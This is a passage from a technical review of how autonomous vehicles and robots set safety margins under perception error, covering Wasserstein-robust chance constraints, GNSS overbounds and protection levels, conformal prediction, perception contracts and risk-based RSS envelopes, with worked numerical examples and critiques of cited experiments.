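### A chance constraint as a CVaR condition

Searching every distribution in a ball directly would be hopeless, but for Wasserstein balls the search reduces to a calculation with the error model alone. Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, prove that the robust chance constraint is exactly equivalent to a condition on CVaR. Let d be the distance from an outcome to the nearest collision, with d = 0 if the outcome is already a collision. The collision probability stays at or below β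 for every distribution within Wasserstein-q distance r of P if and only if

CVaR_{1−β}(−d^q) ≤ −r^q/β.

The designer takes the fraction β of modelled outcomes that come closest to a collision and checks that the average of d^q over them is at least r^q/β.

The proof starts from a standard duality result for the adversary's problem:

worst probability = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γr^q + E_P[max(1 − γd^q, 0)] }.

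Here γ is a price on movement. Turning an outcome into a collision gains the adversary 1 and costs γd^q, so it pays only if the difference is positive. The robust constraint holds if this minimum is at most β. Dividing that inequality by γβ and setting t = −1/γ turns it into

t + E_P[max(−d^q − t, 0)]/β ≤ −r^q/β.

CVaR is the minimum of the left side over t. Hakobyan and colleagues state the result for even values of q, but the same steps work for q = 1.

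Each Wasserstein margin in the table is the average of the worst thousandth of Gaussian errors (β = 0.001), which is 1.68 m, plus a clearance. For Wasserstein-1, the average clearance must be 0.1995/0.001 = 199.5 m, which gives a margin of 201 m. For Wasserstein-2, the root mean square clearance must be 0.25/√0.001 = 7.9 m, which gives 9.6 m.

A designer can also start from a limit on collision probability and calculate the largest permissible Wasserstein-1 radius. With a 1.5 m margin and a limit of 0.01, the closest 1 per cent of outcomes have an average clearance of 0.19 m, so the largest radius is 0.01 × 0.19 m, or 1.9 mm. Among Gaussians with mean zero, a ball of this radius contains only those less than 0.5 per cent wider than the model. Yet the true standard deviation could be as large as 0.64 m before the collision probability reached 0.01. For a rare event, Wasserstein-1 protects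 mainly against a few very large errors, which makes the design overly conservative when the real danger is a slightly wider Gaussian.

Engineers have long used CVaR as a conservative substitute for a chance constraint. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) still does so because the exact form of its constraint is nonconvex and hard to solve. The exact condition of Hakobyan and colleagues treats every collision as d = 0, however severe, and this cut-off at zero is one source of the difficulty. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) gives a version for sampled data that removes the cut-off by adding one binary variable per sample, so large data sets can make the problem slow to solve.

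Hakobyan and colleagues approximate CVaR with random samples. Their experiments use 40 samples and β = 0.05, so the average over the closest 5 per cent uses only two of them. The constraint that the planner checks is therefore a rough estimate, even though the equivalence is exact.

### Setting the radius from samples

If the designer centres the ball on the recorded errors, statistical theory can supply a radius that contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. Under the bound that Hakobyan and colleagues quote, the radius shrinks as the number of samples N grows, but in n dimensions only in proportion to N^(−1/n) once n is large enough. For Wasserstein-1 that rate applies from three dimensions upwards. (The bound as printed gives a faster rate, which seems to belong to the distance raised to a power.)

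Halving the radius for a single distance error takes four times as many samples. An object's position and velocity in the plane are four numbers, so halving the radius takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many. For three such objects, it takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many. A sequence of frames multiplies the dimensions again, so covering runs of errors this way requires a very large number of samples.

Even in one dimension, a Wasserstein ball requires a lot of data. A set of N recorded errors typically lies about 0.64/√N metres, in Wasserstein-1 distance, from the Gaussian with a spread of 0.5 m that produced it. For 1,000 approaches that distance is 2 cm, and a ball of that radius around the Gaussian allows a collision probability of up to 0.045, whereas the true probability is 0.00135. Keeping the worst case within a limit of 0.01 requires a radius of 1.9 mm, which would take about 120,000 approaches.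 By contrast, 299 approaches without an overestimate above 1.5 m are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the collision probability is below 0.01. The Wasserstein ball needs more data because it covers every cost function and every margin at once, which is far more than a designer with one fixed margin needs.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the tails that the data cannot confirm. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the certified radius depends on properties of the unknown distribution. The bound that Hakobyan and colleagues quote requires tails thinner than a Gaussian's, but the obstacles in their own simulations move with Gaussian noise.

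Two recent planners reduce the data required. Gracia and colleagues learn several low-dimensional ambiguity sets instead of one high-dimensional set, which they say often cuts the data and computation by orders of magnitude. Their method assumes that the motion is linear or can be linearised, and that the disturbances have known limits. *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of the data into cells, counts the samples in each and computes a confidence interval for each cell's probability. The radius of its ambiguity ball is the highest transport cost consistent with those intervals and the width of the cells. Because the radius can grow as the planner predicts further ahead, the method uses simulated runs to learn a new ball at selected points. It assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, so its guarantee does not hold for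 errors with a lasting cause, such as glare.

### When conditions change

A radius computed from samples covers only the difference between the recorded errors and the distribution that produced them, not a change to another distribution. Suppose the designer records approaches only in clear air, where the stopping car's errors have a standard deviation of 0.41 m. In fog the standard deviation is 1 m, which puts the fog distribution at a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.47 m from the clear-air distribution. More clear-air data shrink the sampling radius towards zero but do not change this distance.

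Long and colleagues treat the two parts separately. Their method for changed conditions requires the designer to supply a known limit on the distance between the old and new distributions. In the fog example, a ball of radius 0.47 m around the clear-air Gaussian allows a collision probability of 0.42, although the true probability in fog is 0.067. Recording some approaches in fog would be much more useful than enlarging the ball.

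The designer often cannot collect suitable samples. Gahlawat and colleagues observe that the distribution of a moving system's state changes from moment to moment, while the controller receives only one measurement at a time. Perception errors pose a similar problem, because a car meets each exact combination of distance, lighting and traffic only once. Pooling measurements from different moments means assuming again that their errors share a distribution.

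### Planners tested with noisy sensing

In *U-OBCA*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner for tight spaces with errors in the positions of the vehicle and obstacles. The planner represents the vehicle and most obstacles as polygons and requires a minimum clearance with a stated probability at each time step. This constraint must hold for every distribution within a small Wasserstein-1 distance of a Gaussian with known variance, which increases the number of standard deviations of clearance the planner keeps.

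In the main simulation, a 4.8 m vehicle parks in an 8.4 m space while another object moves past. Wang and colleagues planned one path with each method and tested each path against 1,000 random draws of the noise.

| Planner | Runs without a collision | Planning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 1.4% | 10.32 |
| Robust, risk limit 0.1 | 87.0% | 10.54 |
| Robust, risk limit 0.01 | 97.1% | 37.18 |

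The planner minimises an objective that combines parking time, control effort and the error in the final position. With the looser limit, the vehicle follows nearly the same route as it does under the planner that ignores uncertainty, but avoids most of the collisions, and the objective rises by 2 per cent. With the stricter limit, the vehicle waits for the moving object to pass, which raises the objective to 3.6 times its original value. Three older planners that allow for uncertainty but represent the shapes as ellipses found no feasible route.

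A simulated wheelchair succeeded in 97 of 100 random corridors with the robust planner, and in 35 with the planner that ignores uncertainty. Four planners with elliptical shapes succeeded in 82 to 84 corridors and took 12.9 to 13.6 seconds, compared with 11.9 seconds for the robust planner. The robust planner averaged 0.11 seconds per planning step, somewhat longer than the others.

These results provide little evidence about wrong error models, because the simulated noise was Gaussian with the variances the planner assumed. Wang and colleagues also did not test their planner with a radius of zero. By their formula, the radius of 0.001 raises the required clearance from 2.5 to about 2.9 standard deviations at a risk limit of 0.006, which applies to the main clearance constraint in the stricter setting. Most of the protection therefore comes from allowing for noise at all, and most of the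 advantage over the elliptical planners may come from the more accurate shapes.

Hakobyan and colleagues simulated a robot following four paths among moving obstacles whose positions were uncertain. When the robot's motion matched the planner's model, it failed in none of 100 runs on three paths and in two on the fourth. When its motion differed from the model, failure rates rose to between 8 and 86 per cent. Adding an adaptive controller that corrected the motion reduced them to zero on three paths and 1 per cent on the fourth, with a tracking cost 7 to 20 per cent above that of the ideal robot. All versions used the same robust planner, so the comparison measures the benefit of the adaptive controller, not the ambiguity set.

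Long, Yi and colleagues (2024) work more directly from sensor data in *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*. Their controller uses a barrier function, which is positive while the robot is safe, and limits how fast the function may fall. Laser range measurements and position estimates provide noisy samples of this safety condition, and the controller chooses an action that satisfies the condition for all distributions near that of the samples. The condition remains convex, so the controller can find the action in real time without first building a detailed map. They tested the controller in simulation and on wheeled robots in unfamiliar surroundings with moving obstacles.

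A more informative experiment would give the planner one error distribution and the simulated sensor another, and vary the distance between the two over several known values. It would also include a non-robust planner with a wider margin, tuned to lose as much performance as the robust one. Without that comparison, a designer can't tell whether the ambiguity set provides any benefit beyond that of a few extra centimetres of margin.

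### Radii chosen by hand

A fair objection to ambiguity sets is that they only replace one guess with another, since the designer must trust a radius instead of a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Common practice supports this objection. Gracia and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, every earlier sampling-based planner with Wasserstein sets treats the set's size as a tuning parameter. Wang and colleagues call their distance assumption mild because a large enough radius always satisfies it, but they set the radius to 0.001 in simulation without deriving it from data. Hakobyan and colleagues start from a certified radius but tune it to balance caution against performance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the radius falls below the certified value.

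One reply is that a controller can enforce the radius. The adaptive controller of Hakobyan and colleagues compares the robot's predicted and measured motion and cancels much of the difference, which keeps the true distribution of states within a calculable distance of the nominal one. This answers the objection for errors in the motion model, provided the assumed limits on those errors hold. It does not work for perception error, because the controller needs an accurate measurement of the true state, and perception error corrupts that measurement.

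Khatana, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Iterative Covariance Steering for Small-Body Proximity Operations*, apply the same idea to a spacecraft near an asteroid. In 1,000 simulated trials, adaptive control cut violations of the keep-out zone from 32.7 to 0.2 per cent. Again, the same plan was used with and without adaptive control. With the published radius and a risk limit of 0.01, the paper's formula adds a margin of at least 237 m for the radius alone, but the spacecraft's target lies only about 14 m outside the keep-out zone. On these figures, the plan cannot have satisfied the robust constraint.

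Another reply is that a poor guess at the radius can do only modest harm. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) compares a robust controller with an ideal one designed using the true distribution, for linear systems with quadratic costs. The robust controller's extra cost shrinks roughly in proportion to the radius, so a radius twice as large as necessary should roughly double an extra cost that may be small. Collision limits are more sensitive to the radius. For the stopping car with a limit of 0.001, each extra centimetre of Wasserstein-1 radius adds 10 m to the margin.

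The objection holds for safety claims. Showing that the collision probability is below 0.01 for every distribution in a ball doesn't establish safety on the road until someone shows that the true distribution is in the ball. But a radius is easier to check than the shape of a tail, because a designer can measure the distance between errors recorded in different conditions. Instead of choosing a radius, she can also report the largest one at which a decision still meets its limit. For the 1.5 m margin and a limit of 0.01, that radius is 1.9 mm in Wasserstein-1. Fog shifts the error distribution by tens of centimetres, so she can reject the margin.

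## Safety margins and bounds built from error data

Designers can also use recorded errors to find a size that the errors almost never exceed, and keep the machine at least that far from danger. They then need a trustworthy bound on the errors instead of the whole distribution. Aviation has long used such bounds in satellite navigation, because a receiver has to warn the crew when its position estimate may be dangerously wrong, without access to the true position.

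### Overbounds

An aircraft's satellite receiver measures its distance to several satellites and combines the measurements into a position. The error in height, for example, is roughly a weighted sum of the errors in those distances. The weights change as the satellites move, so engineers bound the distance errors and then use the current weights to calculate a bound on the height error.

A Gaussian widened to cover the tail of the distance errors can still underestimate the risk of large errors when measurements are averaged. Suppose the stopping car's sensor has a bias of 0.5 m and a spread of 0.5 m, so one measurement in 1,000 overestimates the distance by more than 2.05 m. A Gaussian with mean zero and a spread of 0.66 m gives the same probability of exceeding 2.05 m. If the car averages four independent measurements, this Gaussian predicts that the average error will exceed 1.02 m once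 in 1,000 times. The actual rate is 18 in 1,000, because averaging shrinks the random part of the error but leaves the bias.

DeCleene introduced the first true overbound in 2000. Let F(x) be the true probability of an error no larger than x, and G(x) the same probability under the bounding distribution. G overbounds F if

G(x) ≥ F(x) wherever F(x) < 1/2, and G(x) ≤ F(x) wherever F(x) ≥ 1/2.

The bounding distribution therefore has at least as much probability beyond every point on either side, including points near the centre. The two conditions force both distributions to have the same median, so no zero-mean Gaussian can overbound the biased sensor's errors. *Principal Gaussian Overbound* explains that engineers adopted zero-mean Gaussians because they are easy to broadcast and to carry from distances to positions.

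DeCleene proved that the sum of the bounding errors also overbounds the sum of the true errors, provided the distributions are symmetric and single-peaked. With a symmetric single peak, adding an independent error pushes more probability out of any central interval than it brings in. The bound on the sum can fail when the distributions have several peaks. Suppose each of two independent errors is 0 with probability 0.6, and +1 m or −1 m with probability 0.2 each. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.19 m overbounds each error. But the sum of the errors is at least +1 m with probability 0.280, slightly more than the 0.276 given by the sum of the two Gaussians. Real errors can have several peaks, and Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions* shows how differing biases produce them.

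Rife and colleagues relaxed these conditions with a pair of distributions, L on the left and R on the right, such that

L(x) ≥ F(x) ≥ R(x) for every x.

Each true error can then be matched with an error from R that is at least as large, so the sum of the errors from R is at least as large as the sum of the true errors, whatever the shape of F. For the biased sensor, R can be a Gaussian with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 m. This gives the correct result that the average of four measurements exceeds 0.5 + 3.09 × 0.25 = 1.27 m once in 1,000 times.

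The designer can often choose between a larger bias and a larger spread in the bounding pair. When the receiver combines measurements, biases add up in full but independent random errors partly cancel, so the better choice depends on how the measurements are combined. In *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff*, Blanch, Liu and Walter (2021) compute a range of such pairs for GPS clock and orbit errors and pick one close to the best. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, by Maliet and colleagues, instead extends DeCleene's single bound to errors that are neither symmetric nor single-peaked.

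All of these sums treat the errors as independent. *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk* considers this justifiable for a position computed from measurements taken at one moment, but notes that receivers increasingly use filters that combine measurements over time. *Overbounding GNSS INS Integration with Unknown Gauss Markov Error Parameters* (2020) warns that the ordinary bounds are not guaranteed to hold in such a filter when errors are correlated. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* develops bounds that account for the measured correlation. A car that tracks objects across video frames has the same problem, since glare can affect every frame in the track.

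### Protection levels and alert limits

Aviation standards limit the probability that the position error exceeds an alert limit without a timely warning. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* explains that a multiplier K converts the permitted probability into a number of standard deviations. For errors in either direction and a probability of one in ten million, K is 5.33. If the overbound for height has a standard deviation of 2 m, the probability of a height error above 10.7 m is at most one in ten million. This distance is the protection level, and the receiver recalculates it as conditions change.

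The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level is smaller, the crew may use the position. If it is larger, the receiver flags the system as unavailable and the crew must navigate by other means. A loose bound therefore keeps the aircraft safe but makes the system unavailable more often.

The stopping car's 1.5 m margin works like an alert limit. With a permitted probability of one in 1,000, the protection level is 1.27 m in clear air, where the spread is 0.41 m, and 3.09 m in fog, where the spread is 1 m. The car could therefore keep its margin in clear air and slow down early in fog. But it would have to recognize the fog, which NHTSA found to be a weakness of Tesla's cameras.

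### Covering a heavy tail

Suppose the designer records 10,000 approaches, and the errors follow the t distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The table shows how wide a zero-mean Gaussian must be to cover the tail down to a given probability.

| Probability of a larger overestimate | Overestimate | Gaussian spread required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 m | 0.56 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 m | 0.95 m |
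| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 m | 1.7 m |
| 1 in 10 million | 64 m | 12.4 m |

The largest of 10,000 overestimates will typically be around 6 m, so the data support widening the Gaussian to a spread of about 1.7 m. The widened Gaussian is very conservative for ordinary errors, giving a collision probability of 0.19 at the 1.5 m margin, where the true probability is 0.0069. But it is far too optimistic about rare errors. Under it, one overestimate in ten million exceeds 9 m, compared with about one in 27,000 under the t distribution. No Gaussian covers the whole tail, because a Gaussian tail eventually falls faster than the tail of any t distribution.

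Data alone can hardly show that the probability of an error exceeding the bound is as low as one in ten million. Even if no such error occurred, the designer would need about 30 million independent approaches to be 95 per cent confident of this. At 100 approaches a day, that would take more than 800 years. A large fleet could collect them sooner, but the sensors, software and mix of weather would have to stay the same throughout. With less data, the claim depends on an assumption about how the tail of the error distribution continues beyond the largest recorded error.

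Satellite navigation reduces its reliance on this assumption by separating ordinary errors from faults. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* describes overbounds for advanced receivers as models of fault-free errors, valid 99.999 per cent of the time. Engineers assign separate probabilities to faults, such as a jump in a satellite's clock. The receiver looks for faults by checking whether measurements from different satellites are consistent, and the protection level must also cover faults this check might miss.

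### Camera-based landing

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to an aircraft that uses a camera to find its position relative to a runway. A neural network locates the four runway corners in the image and gives a Gaussian spread for each. A solver then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners.

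The four corners supply eight image coordinates for six unknowns (three for position and three for orientation), so they can disagree with the fitted solution. The remaining mismatch is called the residual. If the network mistakes some other feature for a corner, part of the mistake shifts the estimated position and part appears in the residual. The method finds the mistake that shifts the position most for a given residual, and calls the ratio of the two the slope, g. It then finds the residual scale, λ, at which its test would still miss the mistake with the permitted probability. The protection level for each direction is

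PL = g_max λ + kσ,

where g_max is the largest slope for any one corner and kσ allows for ordinary noise.

In simulation, with a noise of one pixel and a permitted probability of one in 100,000, the protection level for distance along the approach exceeded 700 m at 2 km from the runway. The levels for sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 m, although the runway was only 50 m wide. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the levels fell to below 140 m along the approach, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m in height. At 1 km, using 20 reference points along the runway instead of four corners cut the level along the approach from over 400 m to about 32 m.

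These figures depend on assumed inputs. The protection level is proportional to the pixel noise, so if the network's estimate of that noise is half the true value, the level is half as wide as it should be. Bruvik and colleagues also assume that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty in any image, independently of the others. They point out that satellite operators have historical fault data, but nobody has comparable data for neural networks that find runway corners.

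An error in the assumed fault rate does limited harm if the faults are independent. By the paper's formulas, a rate ten times higher would raise the fault part of the protection level by only about 15 per cent. The method ignores two simultaneous faults because four corners are not enough to detect them. If faults are independent, this happens in about six of every 100 million images. But a misidentified runway edge, one of the faults the paper mentions, could move two corners at once. If that happened in one image in 10,000, the ignored risk would be ten times the whole permitted probability.

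The paper builds on *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), which developed the residual test and acknowledges that it weakens as the corner errors become correlated. If all the pixel errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a wrong position exactly, and the residual then does not reveal the fault.

### Conformal prediction

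Overbounds use a chosen distribution, usually a Gaussian, to describe the tail. Conformal prediction takes a bound straight from the ranking of recorded errors. The designer collects K errors, called the calibration set, and chooses the share δ of future errors that may exceed the bound. The bound is the k-th smallest recorded error, where

k = (1 − δ)(K + 1), rounded up.

With 999 recorded approaches and δ = 0.01, the designer takes the 990th smallest overestimate as the bound. A new overestimate stays within it with probability at least 0.99, whatever the error distribution. This probability is called the bound's coverage. For the stopping car, the bound would be about 1.16 m if the errors were Gaussian and about 1.31 m if they followed the t distribution, and the designer would not need to know which.

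The proof requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could occur is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it is among the 990 smallest with probability at least 0.99. For δ = 0.001, the bound is the largest of the 999 old errors, and with fewer than 999 there is no finite bound.

The stated coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Long and colleagues tested how often a bound built from a single set reaches that coverage. They predicted where vehicles in nuScenes would be after six seconds by assuming constant speed and heading, and used 1,000 of the prediction errors to set a 90 per cent bound. The ordinary conformal bound achieved at least 90 per cent coverage in only 55 per cent of repeated draws. A corrected version, which sets the bound at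 a slightly higher-ranked error, did so in 89 per cent of draws, close to its target of 90. The correction raised the average bound from 24.0 to 24.8 m.

### When the conditions or the controller change

Exchangeability fails when the conditions change. In the earlier fog example, where one approach in ten is foggy, the bound for δ = 0.01 is about 1.32 m. After the move to the coast, where half the approaches are foggy, 4.7 per cent of overestimates exceed the bound instead of 1 per cent. Even before the move, the bound fails in 9.3 per cent of foggy approaches, because the guarantee holds only on average over all weather.

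A new controller can break exchangeability too. If the designer adds the conformal bound to the car's margin, the car brakes earlier and makes its last estimate from farther away, where errors may be larger than in the calibration data, which were collected with the old controller. Collecting many frames from a few drives causes a different problem, since frames from one drive share the same glare and objects. Ten thousand frames from twenty drives therefore provide far less information about the errors than ten thousand separate drives.

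Long and colleagues calibrated a 90 per cent bound on vehicles driving straight and found that its coverage fell to 66.9 per cent on turning vehicles. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors. In a separate test with an image classifier, coverage fell to 87 per cent under slight image noise and to 50 per cent under the most severe noise.

A designer can widen the bound if the change has a known limit. If no error shifts by more than a distance η, adding η to the bound restores coverage. If a fraction ρ of the errors may also change by any amount, the designer replaces δ with δ − ρ when choosing the rank. For the turning vehicles, with η = 5 m and ρ = 0.05, one version of this method raised average coverage to 90.5 per cent and the radius from 20.3 to 30.2 m. A stricter version, which also allows for an unlucky calibration set, reached 96.9 per cent with a radius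 of 36.7 m.

The fraction ρ must be smaller than δ, so it must be very small when the permitted risk is small. The car's move to the coast changes at least 16 per cent of the error distribution, so ρ alone cannot cover it at any value below 0.01. Setting η to about 0.67 m and ρ to 0.005 covers the change and gives a bound of about 2.3 m. But the designer needs the coastal distribution to choose those values, and with enough coastal data could calibrate directly on it and get a bound of about 2.05 m.

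In the classifier test, Long and colleagues chose η and ρ so that one method reached its target under the mildest corruption. Under more severe corruption, all the methods lost coverage.

### Conformal prediction and distributional robustness

Long and colleagues also compare conformal prediction with distributionally robust optimisation. Both start with a percentile of the recorded errors. To be more cautious, conformal prediction moves to a higher percentile, whereas the robust method adds a distance. The robust method in their comparison uses the Wasserstein-∞ distance, which limits how far any part of the distribution can move instead of limiting the average move.

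The distance that a higher percentile adds to the bound depends on the tail of the error distribution. For the stopping car, going from the 99th to the 99.5th percentile adds 0.12 m if the errors are Gaussian and 0.38 m if they follow the t distribution. The added distance is roughly the change in probability divided by the density of errors near the bound, so it is larger where errors are sparse.

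The robust method can give a finite bound from very few errors, but proving that its radius is large enough requires more assumptions. The radius that Long and colleagues certify is inversely proportional to the lowest density in the range of errors, and the designer rarely knows that density. The certified radius also requires a finite range and a density above zero throughout it, so it does not apply to Gaussian errors. On the vehicle predictions, a hand-picked radius of 3 m gave a bound of 26.9 m, almost the same as the 26.8 m from the simplest corrected conformal method. Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction when conditions stay the same and the calibration set is large enough.

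Neither method directly bounds a missed detection, because a miss has no size in metres. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) addresses missed detections for a robot that has to recognise unsafe areas, such as a wet floor. An area that is hard to detect in one frame is likely to be hard to detect in the next. The paper sets aside part of the permitted risk for the worst situations and uses a deliberately low detection probability for the rest. In the earlier glare example, a designer who knows how common the hard scenes are could set aside 0.02 for them and multiply the miss rates in the others. This gives an upper bound of 0.021 on the crash probability. The true value is 0.015, and assuming independence would wrongly give 0.001.

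### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may report. The stopping car's margin is safe under a simple contract that allows no overestimate above 1.5 m. On the road, the machine needs the reverse, since it has the estimate y and wants the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses the preimage

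M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)},

the set of states that could have produced the estimate. As described earlier, the controller then acts on the riskiest safe state in this set.

By the theorem, the machine stays in its safe set as long as every estimate obeys the contract and two other conditions hold. The controller must keep the machine in that set when perception is perfect, and any action that is safe in one state must also be safe in every less risky state.

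The condition on riskier states suits braking, because braking in time for a near obstacle is also enough for a farther one. It suits steering less well. Suppose the car could be near either the left or the right edge of the lane. If risk is the distance from the centre, both states are equally risky, but steering right moves the car back toward the centre in the first state and out of the lane in the second. Acting on the riskiest state is then not enough, and the car needs either a narrower set of possible states or an action that is safe in every state in the set.

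The paper tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with a car that had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but ordinary camera-based perception kept it safe only in the nine with clear skies. With the correction, it was safe in those nine and in 33 of the other 45. The corrected runs took 2.8 per cent longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

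All 12 remaining failures involved estimates that broke the contract. The contract's preimage came from a neural network trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, not from a first-principles derivation. On new scenarios, the network's set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. A drive contains hundreds of estimates, so many successful runs probably broke the contract at some point too. The theorem does not cover those runs, so their safety is an experimental result.

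With the same perception system and learned sets, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. This may be because the controllers took the car into different states, some of which were poorly represented in the training data. A contract learned from data can therefore fail when the controller changes, just as a conformal bound can.

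### Risk-based safety envelopes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules, proposed by the company Mobileye, that includes a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. It assumes that the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as b_max, while the car behind may accelerate at a for a response time t before braking at b_min or harder. If the rear car travels at v_r and the front one at v_f, the minimum distance is

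d = v_r t + at²/2 + (v_r + at)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max).

Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The required distance is 40.4 m. If the vehicle ahead is actually travelling at 18 m/s, the required distance is 45.1 m. RSS assumes the measured speeds are correct, so this 2 m/s error would leave the car almost 5 m too close.

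Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, extend RSS by choosing the distance so that the probability of needing a larger one stays below a risk threshold. In the example, if the measured speed of the vehicle ahead has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s and the threshold is 0.01, the car assumes a speed 2.33 m/s lower than measured, which raises the distance from 40.4 to 45.9 m. In a simulated motorway merge, they could trade safety against performance by changing the threshold.

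The threshold is only as reliable as the error model. If the true standard deviation of the speed is 1.5 m/s, a distance of 45.9 m is too short 6 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. A designer could replace the assumed Gaussian with an overbound or a conformal bound for the speed, but neither would provide a safety distance for a vehicle that perception has missed.

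## Testing a decision under error models other than the assumed one

A designer can test a finished margin or controller, however she chose or trained it, by holding it fixed and changing the error model. Plotting the failure rate against the size of each kind of change shows which mistakes in the error model would matter and how large they would have to be.

### Varying the assumptions

The stopping car has a margin of 1.5 m and a limit of 0.002 on the collision probability. That probability is 0.00135 at the assumed error spread of 0.5 m and reaches the limit at a spread of about 0.52 m. If the spread is 0.5 m, a bias of just over 6 cm also pushes the probability over the limit. Data from only twenty approaches could not rule out a spread of 0.52 m.

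A designer's choice of what to vary can matter more than how far she varies it. For the detector that misses an object in 10 per cent of frames, doubling the miss rate while keeping misses independent raises the three-frame crash probability from 0.001 to 0.008. In the earlier example, glare in 2 per cent of scenes raised that probability from 0.001 to 0.015 without changing the overall miss rate. She would not find this danger if she tested only higher miss rates.

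Performance can also fall very steeply as the error grows. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, simulated an agent that must come within 2 units of a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. With unbiased estimates, it succeeded in every run. Its success rate was 50.5 per cent with a bias of 2.45 units, 26.3 per cent with 2.60 units and 2.5 per cent with 3.00 units. This is probably because an agent aiming more than 2 units from the true waypoint stops outside the target circle unless noise carries it in. They left out biases between 0 and 2.45 units, so the results do not show where the decline begins.

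With many parameters, plotting every combination is impractical. A designer can instead search for the largest deviation that the design tolerates, as *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* does.

### Simulating from the design model

If the designer simulates a million approaches with errors drawn from the same Gaussian she used to set the margin, she will see about 1,350 collisions, give or take 40. If the true spread is 0.75 m, a million real approaches would produce about 22,800, but the simulation can't reveal this because it doesn't use the true spread. More runs would only estimate the wrong probability more precisely. Such a simulation can reveal a programming mistake or a poor approximation, but not a fault in the error model.

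Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, measured how often an upper limit on the failure rate is too low when it is calculated from simulation alone. They took eight standard reliability-engineering problems and set each one's failure threshold so that the real system failed 1 per cent of the time. They then ran 500 simulations and calculated the usual 95 per cent upper limit. When the simulation matched the real system, the limit was never below 1 per cent in 40 trials. When the component models were slightly wrong, it was too low in 22.5 per cent of trials. When the models were right but the simulated inputs made failure less likely than the real ones, it was too low in 67.5 per cent.

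On one of these problems, the limit with the wrong inputs was 0.6 per cent in all five repetitions, which is the limit for 500 runs without a failure. If 50,000 runs also had no failures, the limit would fall to 0.006 per cent, even further below the true rate.

A useful test therefore needs errors from some other source, such as the actual detector that Corso and colleagues ran in their simulated encounters.

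### Scoring predicted risk against outcomes

A controller that computes a collision probability at every step is making a forecast, and a tester can score it as one. Let P̂ be the predicted probability at a step, and let C be 1 if a collision occurs and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average of

(P̂ − C)²,

and the log loss is the average of

−[C log P̂ + (1 − C) log(1 − P̂)].

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The expected log loss exceeds its minimum by the relative entropy between the true and forecast distributions.

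The log loss is much more sensitive than the Brier score when a forecast understates a rare danger. If the stopping car's true collision probability is 0.0228 and the forecast is 0.00135, the Brier score is only 2 per cent worse than for a forecast of the true probability, but the log loss is 40 per cent worse.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty and the Evaluation* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) applies both scores to a simulated robot driving down a corridor among pedestrians. Every 0.05 seconds, the robot's planner tries 400 variations on its current plan, each two seconds long. It estimates each variation's collision probability from the uncertainty in the robot's position and in the pedestrians' predicted positions. It penalizes risky plans and rejects any above a risk limit.

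They then deliberately gave the planner uncertainties that were too small (overconfident) or too large (underconfident). For localisation, they changed the noise settings of the filter that tracks the robot's position. For prediction, they changed the initial uncertainty about each pedestrian and, in the underconfident case, also increased the variance by 20 per cent at every step. This increase makes the spread grow from 0.22 m to 8.6 m over the two-second plan, which is more than the 6 m width of the corridor.

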